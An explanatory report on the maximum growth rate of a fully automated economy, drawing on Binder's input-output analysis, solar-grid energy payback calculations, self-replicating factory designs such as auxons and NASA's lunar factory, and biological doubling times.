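The maximum growth rate implied by American input-output tables has more than halved since 1947, when the tables begin. Over that time, firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also capital per unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would suit an economy with abundant robots better than one with five workers and a lot of equipment. As a separate test, Binder let a computer choose the best production method from five different years for each of 97 products that had changed little enough to compare. Combined with most of the other changes, this gave rates of 1.69 to 1.84.

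Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. A more cautious combination, which uses old recipes only for the most comparable goods and removes only what human workers need, gives 1.12 a year. These figures include neither a new estimate of depletion nor the cost of giving up fossil fuels.

### Chips as a hidden bottleneck

Some readers of the series expected chip factories to take the longest to copy. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

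Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chip-making is a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions. He added that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more. For example, if the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes two years to build, the economy will be four times as large when the factory opens, so builders have to start four times as many factories as current demand justifies. That would be affordable if data centres made up only 0.5% of output.

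The reply is less convincing for the first few doublings, when money could not immediately buy more lithography machines. The statistics may also hide the problem, because the US government reports capital stocks for only about 70 broad industries and the calculation gives each detailed sector its industry's average. It therefore treats chip factories, which are among the most expensive in the world, as typical computer and electronics factories. Binder acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector and had not examined chips in detail. Binder also agreed that growth would be much slower if AI needed a thousand times more computing than assumed, but did not expect such a situation to last long.

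### The years needed to shift production

The United States could not start growing at the maximum rate immediately, because it makes too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition with a 71-sector version of the tables, holding consumption at today's level and expanding everything else as fast as possible. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while energy takes longest because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand.

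| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Plants staffed round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Neither row includes construction delays. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, round-the-clock plants take 4.3 years to double energy output and another 2.3 years to double it again. If the delay is a year and only 30% of output is reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, since people are still using most of them and houses are of little use for building factories.

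The amount invested at the start matters less than one might expect. If investors put a share s of national income into a machine economy that grows at rate g, and each unit of its yearly output needs k units of capital, the time until it matches the existing economy is:

t = ln(1 + kg/s)/g

Binder finds that investing 13% of national income, about what the United States now puts into physical capital, doubles total output in about five years. If only 0.1% is invested, less than a hundredth as much, doubling takes about twelve years. The smaller investment adds only about seven years because a machine economy that reinvests all its output soon depends mostly on its own production.

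The transition also requires a very rapid increase in robot production. The model projects more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. According to Epoch AI's separate analysis of parts suppliers, factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply. This supports the early part of the projection, but the later part depends on the growth the model is meant to predict.

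### Who would buy the output

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since firms today ultimately produce things because people want them. In the fastest-growing economy, output would be mainly machinery, metal and factories, so most buyers would be other firms, though those firms would still need a reason to keep expanding.

Ordinary consumption would be enough reason for the economy to double the first few times. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Growth far beyond that would depend on new wants, or on companies and countries expanding because their rivals do, neither of which appears in input-output tables.

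### Possible and likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they are very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and then finds the fastest growth that today's production methods allow.

Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth only slowly, because the tasks people still do would hold back the rest. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

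Binder argues that an industrial explosion would be hard to prevent once machines could do all the work. A state or country that banned the robots would lose the industry to one that allowed them, and a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This argument depends on how governments and companies would behave, and it is supported by much less data than the growth rate is. Governments might hesitate for years, or owners might prefer to consume more of what their machines make. With a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy that reinvested only a tenth of its output would take nearly twelve years to double.

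## Engineering calculations: how soon a solar grid repays its energy

Solar systems on sale today take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. An economy that ran entirely on such systems could not double faster than about every eight months, even with free labour. Binder has designed a solar grid that would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, but nobody has built it. Its growth rate would depend more on its factories and power lines than on its panels.

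### Payback times of today's panels

Researchers calculate payback times by life-cycle assessment, which adds up the energy used in every step from mining quartz to scrapping old panels. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) covers a 100-megawatt American plant with silicon panels that follow the Sun. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024), written for the IEA's photovoltaic research programme (IEA PVPS), covers small rooftop systems in Europe. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, covers systems made in Europe.

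| System | Published payback time (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large plant, Phoenix, Arizona | 0.5 | Smith and colleagues |
| Large plant, Fredonia, Kansas | 0.6 | Smith and colleagues |
| Large plant, Seattle, Washington | 1.2 | Smith and colleagues |
| System in southern Europe | 0.9 | Fraunhofer ISE |
| System in northern Europe | 1.1 | Fraunhofer ISE |
| Silicon panels on a European roof | 1.0 | Stucki and colleagues |
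| Cadmium telluride panels on a European roof | 0.8 | Stucki and colleagues |

The latest edition of the Fraunhofer review, Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, still gives about one year, depending on location.

Newer factory data suggest that manufacturing has become cleaner. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber et al., 2026) combines 83 assessments of factories along the silicon supply chain. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) uses these data to estimate that a European rooftop system emits 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 35.8 grams using the 2023 data. Energy payback times may not have fallen as far, because a factory that switches from coal power to hydropower cuts its emissions without using less energy. The new data come from manufacturers bidding in French tenders that reward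 low emissions, so they may understate emissions for the industry as a whole.

Producing the silicon takes most of the electricity used to make a panel. Based on figures from Stucki and colleagues, extracting silicon, purifying it and growing it into crystals uses about 78 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A square metre of wafers needs half a kilogram, including the quarter lost as dust in sawing, so its silicon takes about 40 kilowatt-hours. Making the wafers, cells and panel takes another 16. On a European roof, the finished square metre generates about 204 kilowatt-hours a year, so it repays this electricity in 100 days. Glass, aluminium, mountings, inverters and furnace heat account for most of the rest of the year needed to repay all the energy. *Sustainability outlook for leading silicon photovoltaic technologies from 2023–2034 in Europe* (Willis, Rigby and colleagues, 2026) also finds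 that silicon purification, crystal growth and glass-making are especially energy-intensive.

### Primary energy or delivered electricity

Smith and colleagues convert the plant's electricity to primary energy by dividing it by the efficiency of the local grid, which is about a third. Each kilowatt-hour from the panels then counts as about three kilowatt-hours of primary energy, the amount ordinary power stations would have used to supply it. Counting the output as plain electricity would make all the times in the table longer.

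Over its 30-year life, the Kansas plant needs 0.07 joules of primary energy for each joule of electricity it generates. Multiplying 0.07 by 30 years gives a payback time of 2.1 years when output is counted as electricity. This is more than three times the published 0.6 years.

The payback time for a solar-powered machine economy would fall between the two figures. Its panels would not replace fuel-burning power stations, so the three-for-one credit would not apply. But its factories would also run on solar electricity, which would avoid the losses in those power stations. If all the energy used to build the plant had been electricity, the two changes would cancel and the payback time would stay at 0.6 years. If it had all been fuel burned for heat, and electric furnaces needed as much energy as the fuel supplied, the payback time would be 2.1 years. Binder's figure of nearly 1.6 years for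 solar power, from American economic statistics, lies within this range.

Under the primary-energy method, as Fraunhofer ISE points out, a panel has a longer payback time on a more efficient grid, even though it generates the same amount of electricity. IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* ask analysts to state which method they used.

### How far the trend could go

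Fraunhofer ISE finds that the energy payback time of silicon rooftop systems fell by 15.7% with each doubling of cumulative production over 24 years. Covering all land with panels would take about fourteen more doublings of solar output. If the trend continued that far, a one-year payback time would shrink to about 33 days. Shulman made a similar extrapolation in 2020 and suggested that payback could eventually take weeks or even days.

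Such a trend cannot continue indefinitely, because making any material takes some minimum amount of energy. Binder therefore starts instead from the materials a solar grid needs and adds up the energy required to make each one.

### Energy per kilogram

The Gibbs floor is the least energy thermodynamics allows for turning natural raw materials into a product. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and no furnace can separate the two using less than the energy of that bond. The table compares the floor with the energy Binder assumes today's processes use.

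| Material | Today's processes (MJ per kg) | Gibbs floor (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium oxide, deposited as a thin film | 200 | 0.02 |

The theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero because much of it comes from sulphide ores, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Producers still use a lot of energy because they have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper.

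The best iron and aluminium plants already operate within a factor of about two of the floor, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer usually requires more elaborate equipment, which takes energy to make. Binder therefore looks for savings mainly in using less material. The energy needed per kilogram mostly varies by no more than about a factor of ten between materials, but one layer of a panel can be thousands of times thinner than another.

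### A film that lasts one year

An ordinary solar panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, two-thirds of it glass, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Most of that weight helps the panel withstand decades of weather. Durability matters little in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designs for one year of service.

The result is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, much like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two perovskite layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, enough to absorb about 99% of the light they can use. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel.

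| Part of the film | Grams per m² | MJ per m² |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and filler | 67.8 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Perovskite | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| Steel staples | 11.0 | 0.14 |
| Electrodes and other thin layers | 9.9 | 0.23 |
| Extruding and laminating | – | 0.32 |
| **Total** | **99.5** | **4.08** |

At Binder's usual 40 watts per square metre, the film's payback time is:

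4.08 MJ / 40 W = 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days

That output requires 25% efficiency, which is optimistic because the best full-size perovskite module reaches 19.6%. The plastic takes little energy to make, partly because it starts as fossil fuel. Polyethylene releases about 46 MJ per kilogram when burned, so making it from carbon dioxide and water would take at least that much. Making the plastic this way would alone raise the film's payback time to at least a day and a half.

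### Cables, converters and batteries

To supply a factory, the film needs copper cables to carry its current to a converter in the middle of each one-hectare field, where the voltage is raised for transmission. Per square metre of film, the cables add 0.51 MJ to the energy to be repaid and the converter adds 1.43 MJ, which brings the payback time to 1.7 days. Binder chooses silicon switches for the converter, although silicon carbide is more efficient, because silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a fast-doubling economy. The silicon switches require a magnetic core 2.7 times heavier.

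Batteries are harder to make light. The strength of a material's chemical bonds limits how much energy it can store and also determines how much energy it takes to make. A battery therefore usually takes far more energy to build than it can hold. Binder avoids this problem by storing energy in iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain.

An iron-air battery charges by turning iron oxide into metallic iron and discharges by letting the iron rust again. In Binder's design, each megajoule of storage takes 3.8 MJ to build. The largest part, 1.44 MJ, goes into the first charge, because iron in ore is more oxidised than iron in the discharged battery. Supplying one watt through a twelve-hour night requires 0.043 MJ of storage, which takes about 0.17 MJ to build, or two days of output at one watt.

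These batteries return about 55% of the electricity put into them, so the grid needs about a third more panels. Lithium-ion batteries return 85% to 90% but need about ten times as much material for the same storage. If they also take ten times as much energy to make, building enough of them to cover one night would use nearly three weeks of output.

### Power lines

Long-distance transmission lines take more energy to build than the panels or the batteries. The share of power a line loses falls with the square of its voltage, so engineers can use much thinner wire at high voltage, but they need taller towers to keep it clear of the ground. Binder finds that the best compromise is around 500,000 volts. At that voltage, making the aluminium, steel and other materials takes 0.44 MJ for each kilowatt carried one kilometre, or 440 MJ over 1,000 kilometres. One kilowatt delivers that much energy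 in about five days.

The table gives the embodied energy for each watt of average delivered power. One megajoule per watt equals a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

| Design | Panels (MJ/W) | Cables, converters and lines (MJ/W) | Batteries (MJ/W) | Payback, today's processes (days) | Payback at the Gibbs floor (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, daytime only | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | 1.7 | 0.4 |
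| On site, day and night | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 km, daytime only | 0.11 | 0.95 | – | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 km, day and night | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km, day and night | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, adding batteries shortens the energy payback time. Without batteries, the line must carry the noon peak but is unused at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line carrying the same energy steadily.

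Storage and transmission losses also reduce the maximum size of the economy. In the 1,000-kilometre design, each delivered watt needs about 1.5 times as much film as a watt used on the spot in daylight. Covering all land would deliver about 4 PW around the clock, instead of 6 PW.

Binder estimates that fossil fuels and nuclear power could in principle also have payback times of days to weeks. However, fossil fuels would run out and damage the climate, and nuclear stations are large and slow to build.

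### Counting the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy that goes into the grid, but not the energy needed to build the smelters, chip plants and trucks that produce it. That extra energy hardly matters when spread over a 25-year life. But in an economy growing at rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ old. At 10% a day, that is ten days, so the average machine has had little time to make up for the energy used to build it.

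Binder gives every plant a break-even time b, the time it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules (million megajoules) to build. It makes about 810 tonnes of metal a year, and that metal has an embodied energy of 62 terajoules, so the cell breaks even in about 16 days.

If a production step adds t days to the grid's payback time directly, its plant adds another λtb days. Adding up all 36 steps gives a total payback time of T + λM, where T is the original 10.4 days and M, the sum of every t times b, is 154 days squared. At the maximum growth rate, λ multiplied by the payback time equals 1:

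λT + λ²M = 1

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is:

λ = (−T + √(T² + 4M)) / 2M = (−10.4 + 26.9) / 308 = 0.054 per day

The grid and its factories could therefore double in 0.69/0.054 ≈ 13 days. If the factories were left out, the doubling time would be about seven days. Aluminium smelting, transmission towers and silicon power chips together make up 60% of M, so long power lines slow the doubling through both their own materials and the plants that make them.

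Builders also have to spend this energy before the new equipment starts running. Binder estimates that robots could build most of the plants in two to three weeks. Aluminium cells and porcelain kilns would take up to five weeks because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Materials would spend another day or two in processing, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. These delays lengthen the doubling time from 13 days to 16. Even with a twelve-day wait at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays within about a month.

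As a check, Binder replaced the lightweight plants with the capital that American industries used in 2017. This raised the doubling time, before delays, from 13 days to 32. The result is the most reassuring in the analysis because it doesn't depend on guesses about how light a factory could be, though it still assumes the new film and batteries, and robots to do the work.

### Running out of materials

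Even a very light grid would need large amounts of some scarce elements. Geologists distinguish reserves, which companies could mine at a profit today, from resources, which also include deposits that are too expensive to mine or known with less certainty.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1 PW | Needed for 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | – |
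| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 74 | 6.0 | – |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | At least 2,000 |

Caesium and iodine reserves would run out first, before the grid reached 100 TW, about five times today's energy use. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium is harder to find elsewhere, but only the perovskite layers use it, and Binder expects caesium-free versions to be possible. Tin reserves would run out at about 500 TW, and Binder names no substitute.

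The figures in the table imply that a grid of 1.7 PW would use all known copper resources, and one of about 1.4 PW would use the 350 million tonnes of nickel. The copper result conflicts with Binder's claim that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, but the cables would be thicker and the converters heavier. Most of the nickel is in the batteries, and replacing it would require a new electrode design.

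The table covers building the grid once, but every part lasts only a year, so an economy that had stopped growing would have to replace the whole grid every year. With a payback time of 10.4 days, this would take about 3% of the grid's yearly output, compared with 4% for a panel that repays its energy in one year and lasts 25. Handling the material would be much harder. Film over all the Earth's land would contain about ten billion tonnes of plastic, more than twenty times what the world now makes in a year, and around 2 grams of lead per square metre. Unless recycling recovered nearly all of the scarce metals each year, reserves would run out much sooner. An economy that had filled its land would do better to switch to durable panels.

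### Which assumptions matter most

Several parts of the design are unproven. No perovskite film this thin has lasted a year outdoors, and published tests of perovskite cells typically run for about 1,000 hours or less. The battery's catalyst, made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last more than 4,000 hours of discharging in a year. Binder also had the AI model Claude size the plants and estimate how long each would take to build. By its estimates, most of the main plants are between one and six times lighter than those in present-day industry per unit of energy passing through them, and the transport fleet is nineteen times lighter because it runs around the clock.

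The equation for λ shows how much each of these uncertainties matters. Binder calculated the results in the table below for the original design, the on-site grid and present-day factories. The other results come from putting different values into the same equation.

| Change to the 1,000 km day-and-night design | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|
| None, and no delays | 13 |
| Factories beside the panels, so no long lines | 7 |
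| Film takes twice as much energy to make | 14 |
| Half of all energy goes to other uses | 21 |
| Factories as heavy as today's | 32 |
| Each factory takes a year to build | 51 |
| Factories as heavy as today's that take a year to build | 80 |
| Nine-tenths of all energy goes to other uses | 81 |

The film matters little because it makes up only about a sixth of the grid's embodied energy. Its lifespan matters even less while growth is fast. If it fell apart after a month, the economy would have doubled twice by then, and the extra film would add only about half a day to the payback time. If the catalyst failed, Binder estimates that simpler ones would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

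Construction time is a much larger risk. No smelter or chip plant has been built in the two to three weeks that Binder assumes. Even with year-long construction and today's heavy factories, the energy system could double in under three months, several times faster than an economy running on today's solar panels would.

The share of energy left over for growth matters just as much. An economy that used nine-tenths of its power for other purposes, such as computing and transport, would need 81 days to double its grid, even with Binder's lightweight factories and no delays. The calculation doesn't estimate this share because it includes only the grid and the plants that supply it.

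For the same reason, the 13 days is a limit on how fast the whole economy could grow, not a forecast. The equation leaves out most of the energy and time needed to make robots and computer chips. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but complex machines might, because they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. Even with free energy, the American economy in Binder's model takes five and a half months to double. If Binder's grid worked, the machines that used its power would probably be the slowest things to copy.

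## Design studies and biology: self-replicating factories and organisms

Of the two best-known designs for complete self-replicating industries, one would double in three to six months and the other in about a year. Binder's estimates for a whole economy are similar, although they are based on economic statistics rather than on soil, furnaces and robots. Some organisms copy themselves in under two hours, but they do far less than an economy has to.

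### A desert colony of robots

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for a colony of robots that would turn desert soil, air and sunlight into more robots and solar panels. They called the robots auxons, from the Greek for "grow". Different auxons would dig, carry soil to furnaces, shape metal into parts, or fit the parts together. Once the colony was large enough, its owners would stop its growth and use its electricity for purposes such as desalinating seawater.

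*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the colony's robots as 10 to 30 centimetres in size, with about one for every ten square metres. They run on a raised ceramic track that forms a grid of one-metre squares and supplies their electricity. Long, narrow kilns make new sections of track. According to Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself*, the colony has no central computer. Each robot reacts only to its immediate surroundings, so losing one has little effect.

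Ordinary soil contains the main metals a factory needs, but at low concentrations and mostly as oxides. It is about 5% iron, for example, compared with 30% in a good mine. Aluminium smelters normally use a fluorine compound to lower the melting point of the oxide, but fluorine is too rare in soil for the colony to depend on it. Lackner and Wendt chose a process that recycles its own chemicals:

1. Furnaces heat soil with silicon, which takes the oxygen from iron, magnesium, sodium and potassium. The metals come off as liquids or gases, and the silicon becomes silicon dioxide.
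2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the silicon dioxide, leaving silicon and carbon monoxide. Carbon also frees aluminium from its oxide.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give carbon and water.
4. Electricity splits the water into oxygen and hydrogen, and the hydrogen goes back to the third step.

Overall, the process uses electricity to separate soil into metals, silicon and oxygen. Some of the furnaces have to reach 2,300 °C. Companies had already tried these reactions one at a time. Reynolds Metals, for instance, built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon. The plant worked but cost too much to run.

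Bass reports that a colony covering a million square kilometres could generate 25 times the world's electricity output at the time. That is about 37 watts per square metre, close to Binder's 40. To double every six months, the colony would need an energy payback time of at most 8.7 months. Building each square metre, including the panel and its share of the robots, track and furnaces, would therefore have to take less than about 840 MJ. Doubling every three months would halve that limit.

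The six-month budget is tight. The robots scrape up an inch of soil, which weighs roughly 40 kilograms per square metre, and removing all its oxygen would take about 600 MJ even in a perfect process. The colony would not have to refine all the soil, since the ceramic track can keep its oxygen, but furnaces this hot would lose a lot of heat. In an all-electric economy, an ordinary solar plant in Kansas would take 7 to 25 months to generate as much energy as was used to build it, without counting any robots or smelters.

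A colony that started at the size of a football field and doubled every six months would cover a million square kilometres in about 14 years and North America in 16. Bass writes that it could cover the continent in ten years, but by then it would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres. The largest colony Bass describes would cover 10 million square kilometres, about the area of Canada, and supply some 370 TW, or 18 times present energy use. Estimates of the cost of developing the system ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

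Lackner and Wendt did not show that the colony could make all its own parts. Freitas and Merkle note that the design separates the ten most common elements in soil but does not specify which elements the robots, furnaces, heat sensors and chip plant would contain. Hydrogen leaks easily from equipment at 1,800 °C, as Lackner and Wendt acknowledged, and it can explode when it mixes with air. Other designers of self-replicating factories rejected this kind of refining and chose acids that work at lower temperatures.

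### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA gathered engineers and academics at the University of Santa Clara for a ten-week study of automation in space. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the results, including a design for a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and grow by processing lunar soil.

| Feature | Estimate |
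|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tonnes |
| Diameter once unpacked | 120 metres |
| Power | 1.7 megawatts (range 0.47 to 11.5) |
| Time to make its own mass in new machinery | One working year |
| Share of its own parts and materials | 100%, as a design goal |

Robots would first use focused sunlight to melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Others would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring the soil to two chemical plants, which would extract the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. Casting machines and lasers would shape the parts, and more robots would assemble them. A canopy of solar cells would cover the site, three or four metres above the ground.

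Running at 1.7 megawatts for a year to make 100 tonnes of machinery, the factory would use about 540 MJ per kilogram, seven times what Binder assumes for aluminium. Near the Moon's equator, a disc 120 metres across would receive an average of about 10 megawatts of sunlight during the lunar day, so the canopy could supply 1.7 megawatts with cells that were 17% efficient. At the top of the range, 11.5 megawatts, the factory would need more power than the sunlight falling on it, so the canopy would have to extend well beyond the walls.

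The team assumed a copying time of one year and a mass of 100 tonnes as reasonable starting points, then estimated the machines and power required. They chose the mass partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried it. Freitas and Gilbreath call the figures crude and the design a proof of principle. In their growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night.

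According to the study, the factory could produce about a million tonnes a year after ten working years. If each factory worked alone on its own copy, output would reach 51,200 tonnes a year. The higher figure assumes that all the factories work together on one copy at a time, so that each copy starts helping sooner. But in the formula behind it, the first factory finishes its first copy in six months instead of a year. Even if every new machine started work the moment it was finished, nine years of growth after the set-up year would give only about 810,000 tonnes a year.

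### Parts from outside

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a factory could make 90% to 96% of what it needed. Engineers call the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts" because they are small but essential. Computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments are typical examples.

Imported parts can stop exponential growth even when they make up a small share of each copy. If rockets can land 100 tonnes of parts on the Moon each year and 4% of every copy has to come from Earth, the factories can add at most 2,500 tonnes a year. A 100-tonne factory that doubled every year would reach that limit in less than five doublings, then grow by the same amount each year. Cutting the imported share to 0.4% would allow only 3.3 more doublings. Exponential growth could continue only if the factories imported nothing or their suppliers grew as fast as they did.

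A colony on Earth could buy chips from existing manufacturers, so it could grow much larger before this happened. But a machine economy bigger than today's whole economy would have no outside supplier.

Making the last few parts locally takes much more raw material. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of each element:

R = (element's share of the factory) / (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered)

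If the plant recovers 93% of an element that makes up 0.1% of the factory but only 0.01% of the soil, it needs about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply that element. The same soil can supply every element, so the total is set by the element that requires the most soil.

| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil needed per kg of factory |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
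| Average American materials use, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Detailed mix based on American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three could make over 90% of their mass from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The last few per cent account for nearly all the digging, which takes energy. If processing a kilogram of soil took just 1 MJ, the 84-element mix would need almost 3,000 MJ per kilogram of factory, more than five times the lunar factory's entire energy budget. A self-replicating factory would have to use far fewer elements than ordinary industry, even if that made its machines work less well.

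Making a missing part also requires another machine, which has its own parts. If each part on the list adds an average of m new ones, the finished list is 1/(1 − m) times as long as the original. It doubles if m is 0.5, becomes a hundred times as long if m is 0.99, and never ends if m is 1 or more. A finite list does exist, because the machines and workers in today's economy together make every machine in use. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set could be.

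Chips are the hardest parts for a self-replicating factory to make. The NASA team allotted 7 of the 100 tonnes and about 20 kilowatts to a chip plant, according to Freitas and Merkle. Modern chip factories are vastly larger, so the lunar plant could have made only simple chips. Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes made of nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron alloy, all of which the Moon could supply. Tubes are much easier to make, but they use far more power per calculation, which would be a serious drawback for an economy that ran on AI.

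### Growth at the edge

A factory surrounded by other factories has no free ground to build a copy on. Freitas and Merkle describe the simplest case, in which identical units tile a flat surface and each can build only on a neighbouring space. Growth stops being exponential after three generations for triangular units, four for squares and five for hexagons. After that, only the units at the edge can reproduce.

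The perimeter of a round colony grows in proportion to its radius, while the colony's area grows with the square of the radius. If the edge advances at a constant speed, each doubling of the area takes longer than the last. When the edge advances one kilometre a year, the area takes five months to double from a radius of one kilometre, and 41 years from a radius of 100 kilometres.

This limit does not apply if machines in the middle can send what they make to the edge. Exponential growth can then continue, but the edge has to move faster as the colony grows. An auxon colony that covered a million square kilometres and doubled every six months would have to advance by about a kilometre a day. If each square metre of the colony weighed 20 kilograms, about 21 tonnes of new machinery would have to cross every metre of the edge each day. Railways spaced 13 kilometres apart around the edge could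 carry this load if each moved 100 million tonnes a year. A colony ten times as wide would need railways ten times as close together.

Transport would use relatively little energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes 0.3 MJ to move a tonne one kilometre, roughly what rail freight uses now. Carrying 20 kilograms from the centre of the colony to its edge would take about 3 MJ, compared with the 840 MJ available to build each square metre. Lighter equipment would also reduce rail traffic. Binder's plastic solar film weighs 100 grams per square metre, so delivering it would take one two-hundredth as much traffic as delivering 20 kilograms.

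Builders could also start many colonies far apart, each with its own edge and its own supply of soil. This would delay the slowdown until the colonies met. By then they would have covered most of the available land, and sunlight would limit their growth however well they moved materials.

### How fast organisms double

The fastest-growing organisms that live on sunlight double in about two hours. Yu and colleagues (2015) measured a doubling time of 1.9 hours for a strain of the single-celled cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus*. They grew it at 41 °C under constant bright light, in air enriched with carbon dioxide. Larger organisms take longer. One of the fastest-growing flowering plants, a duckweed barely a millimetre across, takes just over a day to double.

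Cyanobacteria and algae are good examples of self-replication from raw materials. Many can make nearly everything they contain from water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, using light for energy. They need no outside factory to supply the equivalent of chips, although each cell carries complex molecular machinery for reading and copying its genes.

The two-hour figure applies only when the cells have more light than they need. Dry algae contain about 20 MJ per kilogram, so a pond that receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and stores 3% of it can add about 26 grams of dry algae per square metre a day. If the pond already holds 100 grams per square metre, doubling that takes about four days. From then on, the cells at the top shade those below, and the pond adds roughly the same amount each day however many cells it contains. Fast biological growth therefore shows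 how quickly small replicators can copy themselves, but it is little guide to how quickly they can collect energy for further growth once they cover a surface.

### From rats to robots

Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to estimate how fast machines could eventually double. They exclude bacteria as too simple to build a modern economy and look for the fastest-growing animals with brains. They report that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. They also argue that smaller machines could copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area per gram through which to take in material.

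Davidson and Hadshar's other argument extends the learning trend that they expect to speed up growth. Starting from a doubling time of one year, they project the doubling time when robots use 5% of the Earth's sunlight. It is a few days in their cautious case, a few hours in their middle case, and less than a second in their most aggressive case. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the trend must stop somewhere, but the calculation doesn't show where. They also warn that some other type of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

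Rats are weak evidence for self-replicating industry because they do not live on raw materials. They eat food that plants have made and cannot produce many of the amino acids and vitamins they need, so they are like a factory that imports most of its parts. The six-week figure leaves out the months it takes to grow grain. Algae make their own materials, but they have no brains and build nothing larger than a cell. No organism combines the speed of bacteria, the self-sufficiency of algae and the abilities of an animal.

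Freitas and Merkle also compare replicators by size, using a trend in which copying time rises with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long. If a 300-gram rat takes six weeks, a 20-kilogram machine should take about 17 weeks. Lackner and Wendt's auxons, which weigh about 20 kilograms, would take 20 weeks. This agreement is partly luck, because another design that Freitas and Merkle place on the same trend fits it poorly. That design, a 443-tonne space probe, would take 54 years to copy itself. It is 4.4 times as heavy as the lunar factory, so by this trend it should take about one and a half times as long, but it would take 54 times as long.

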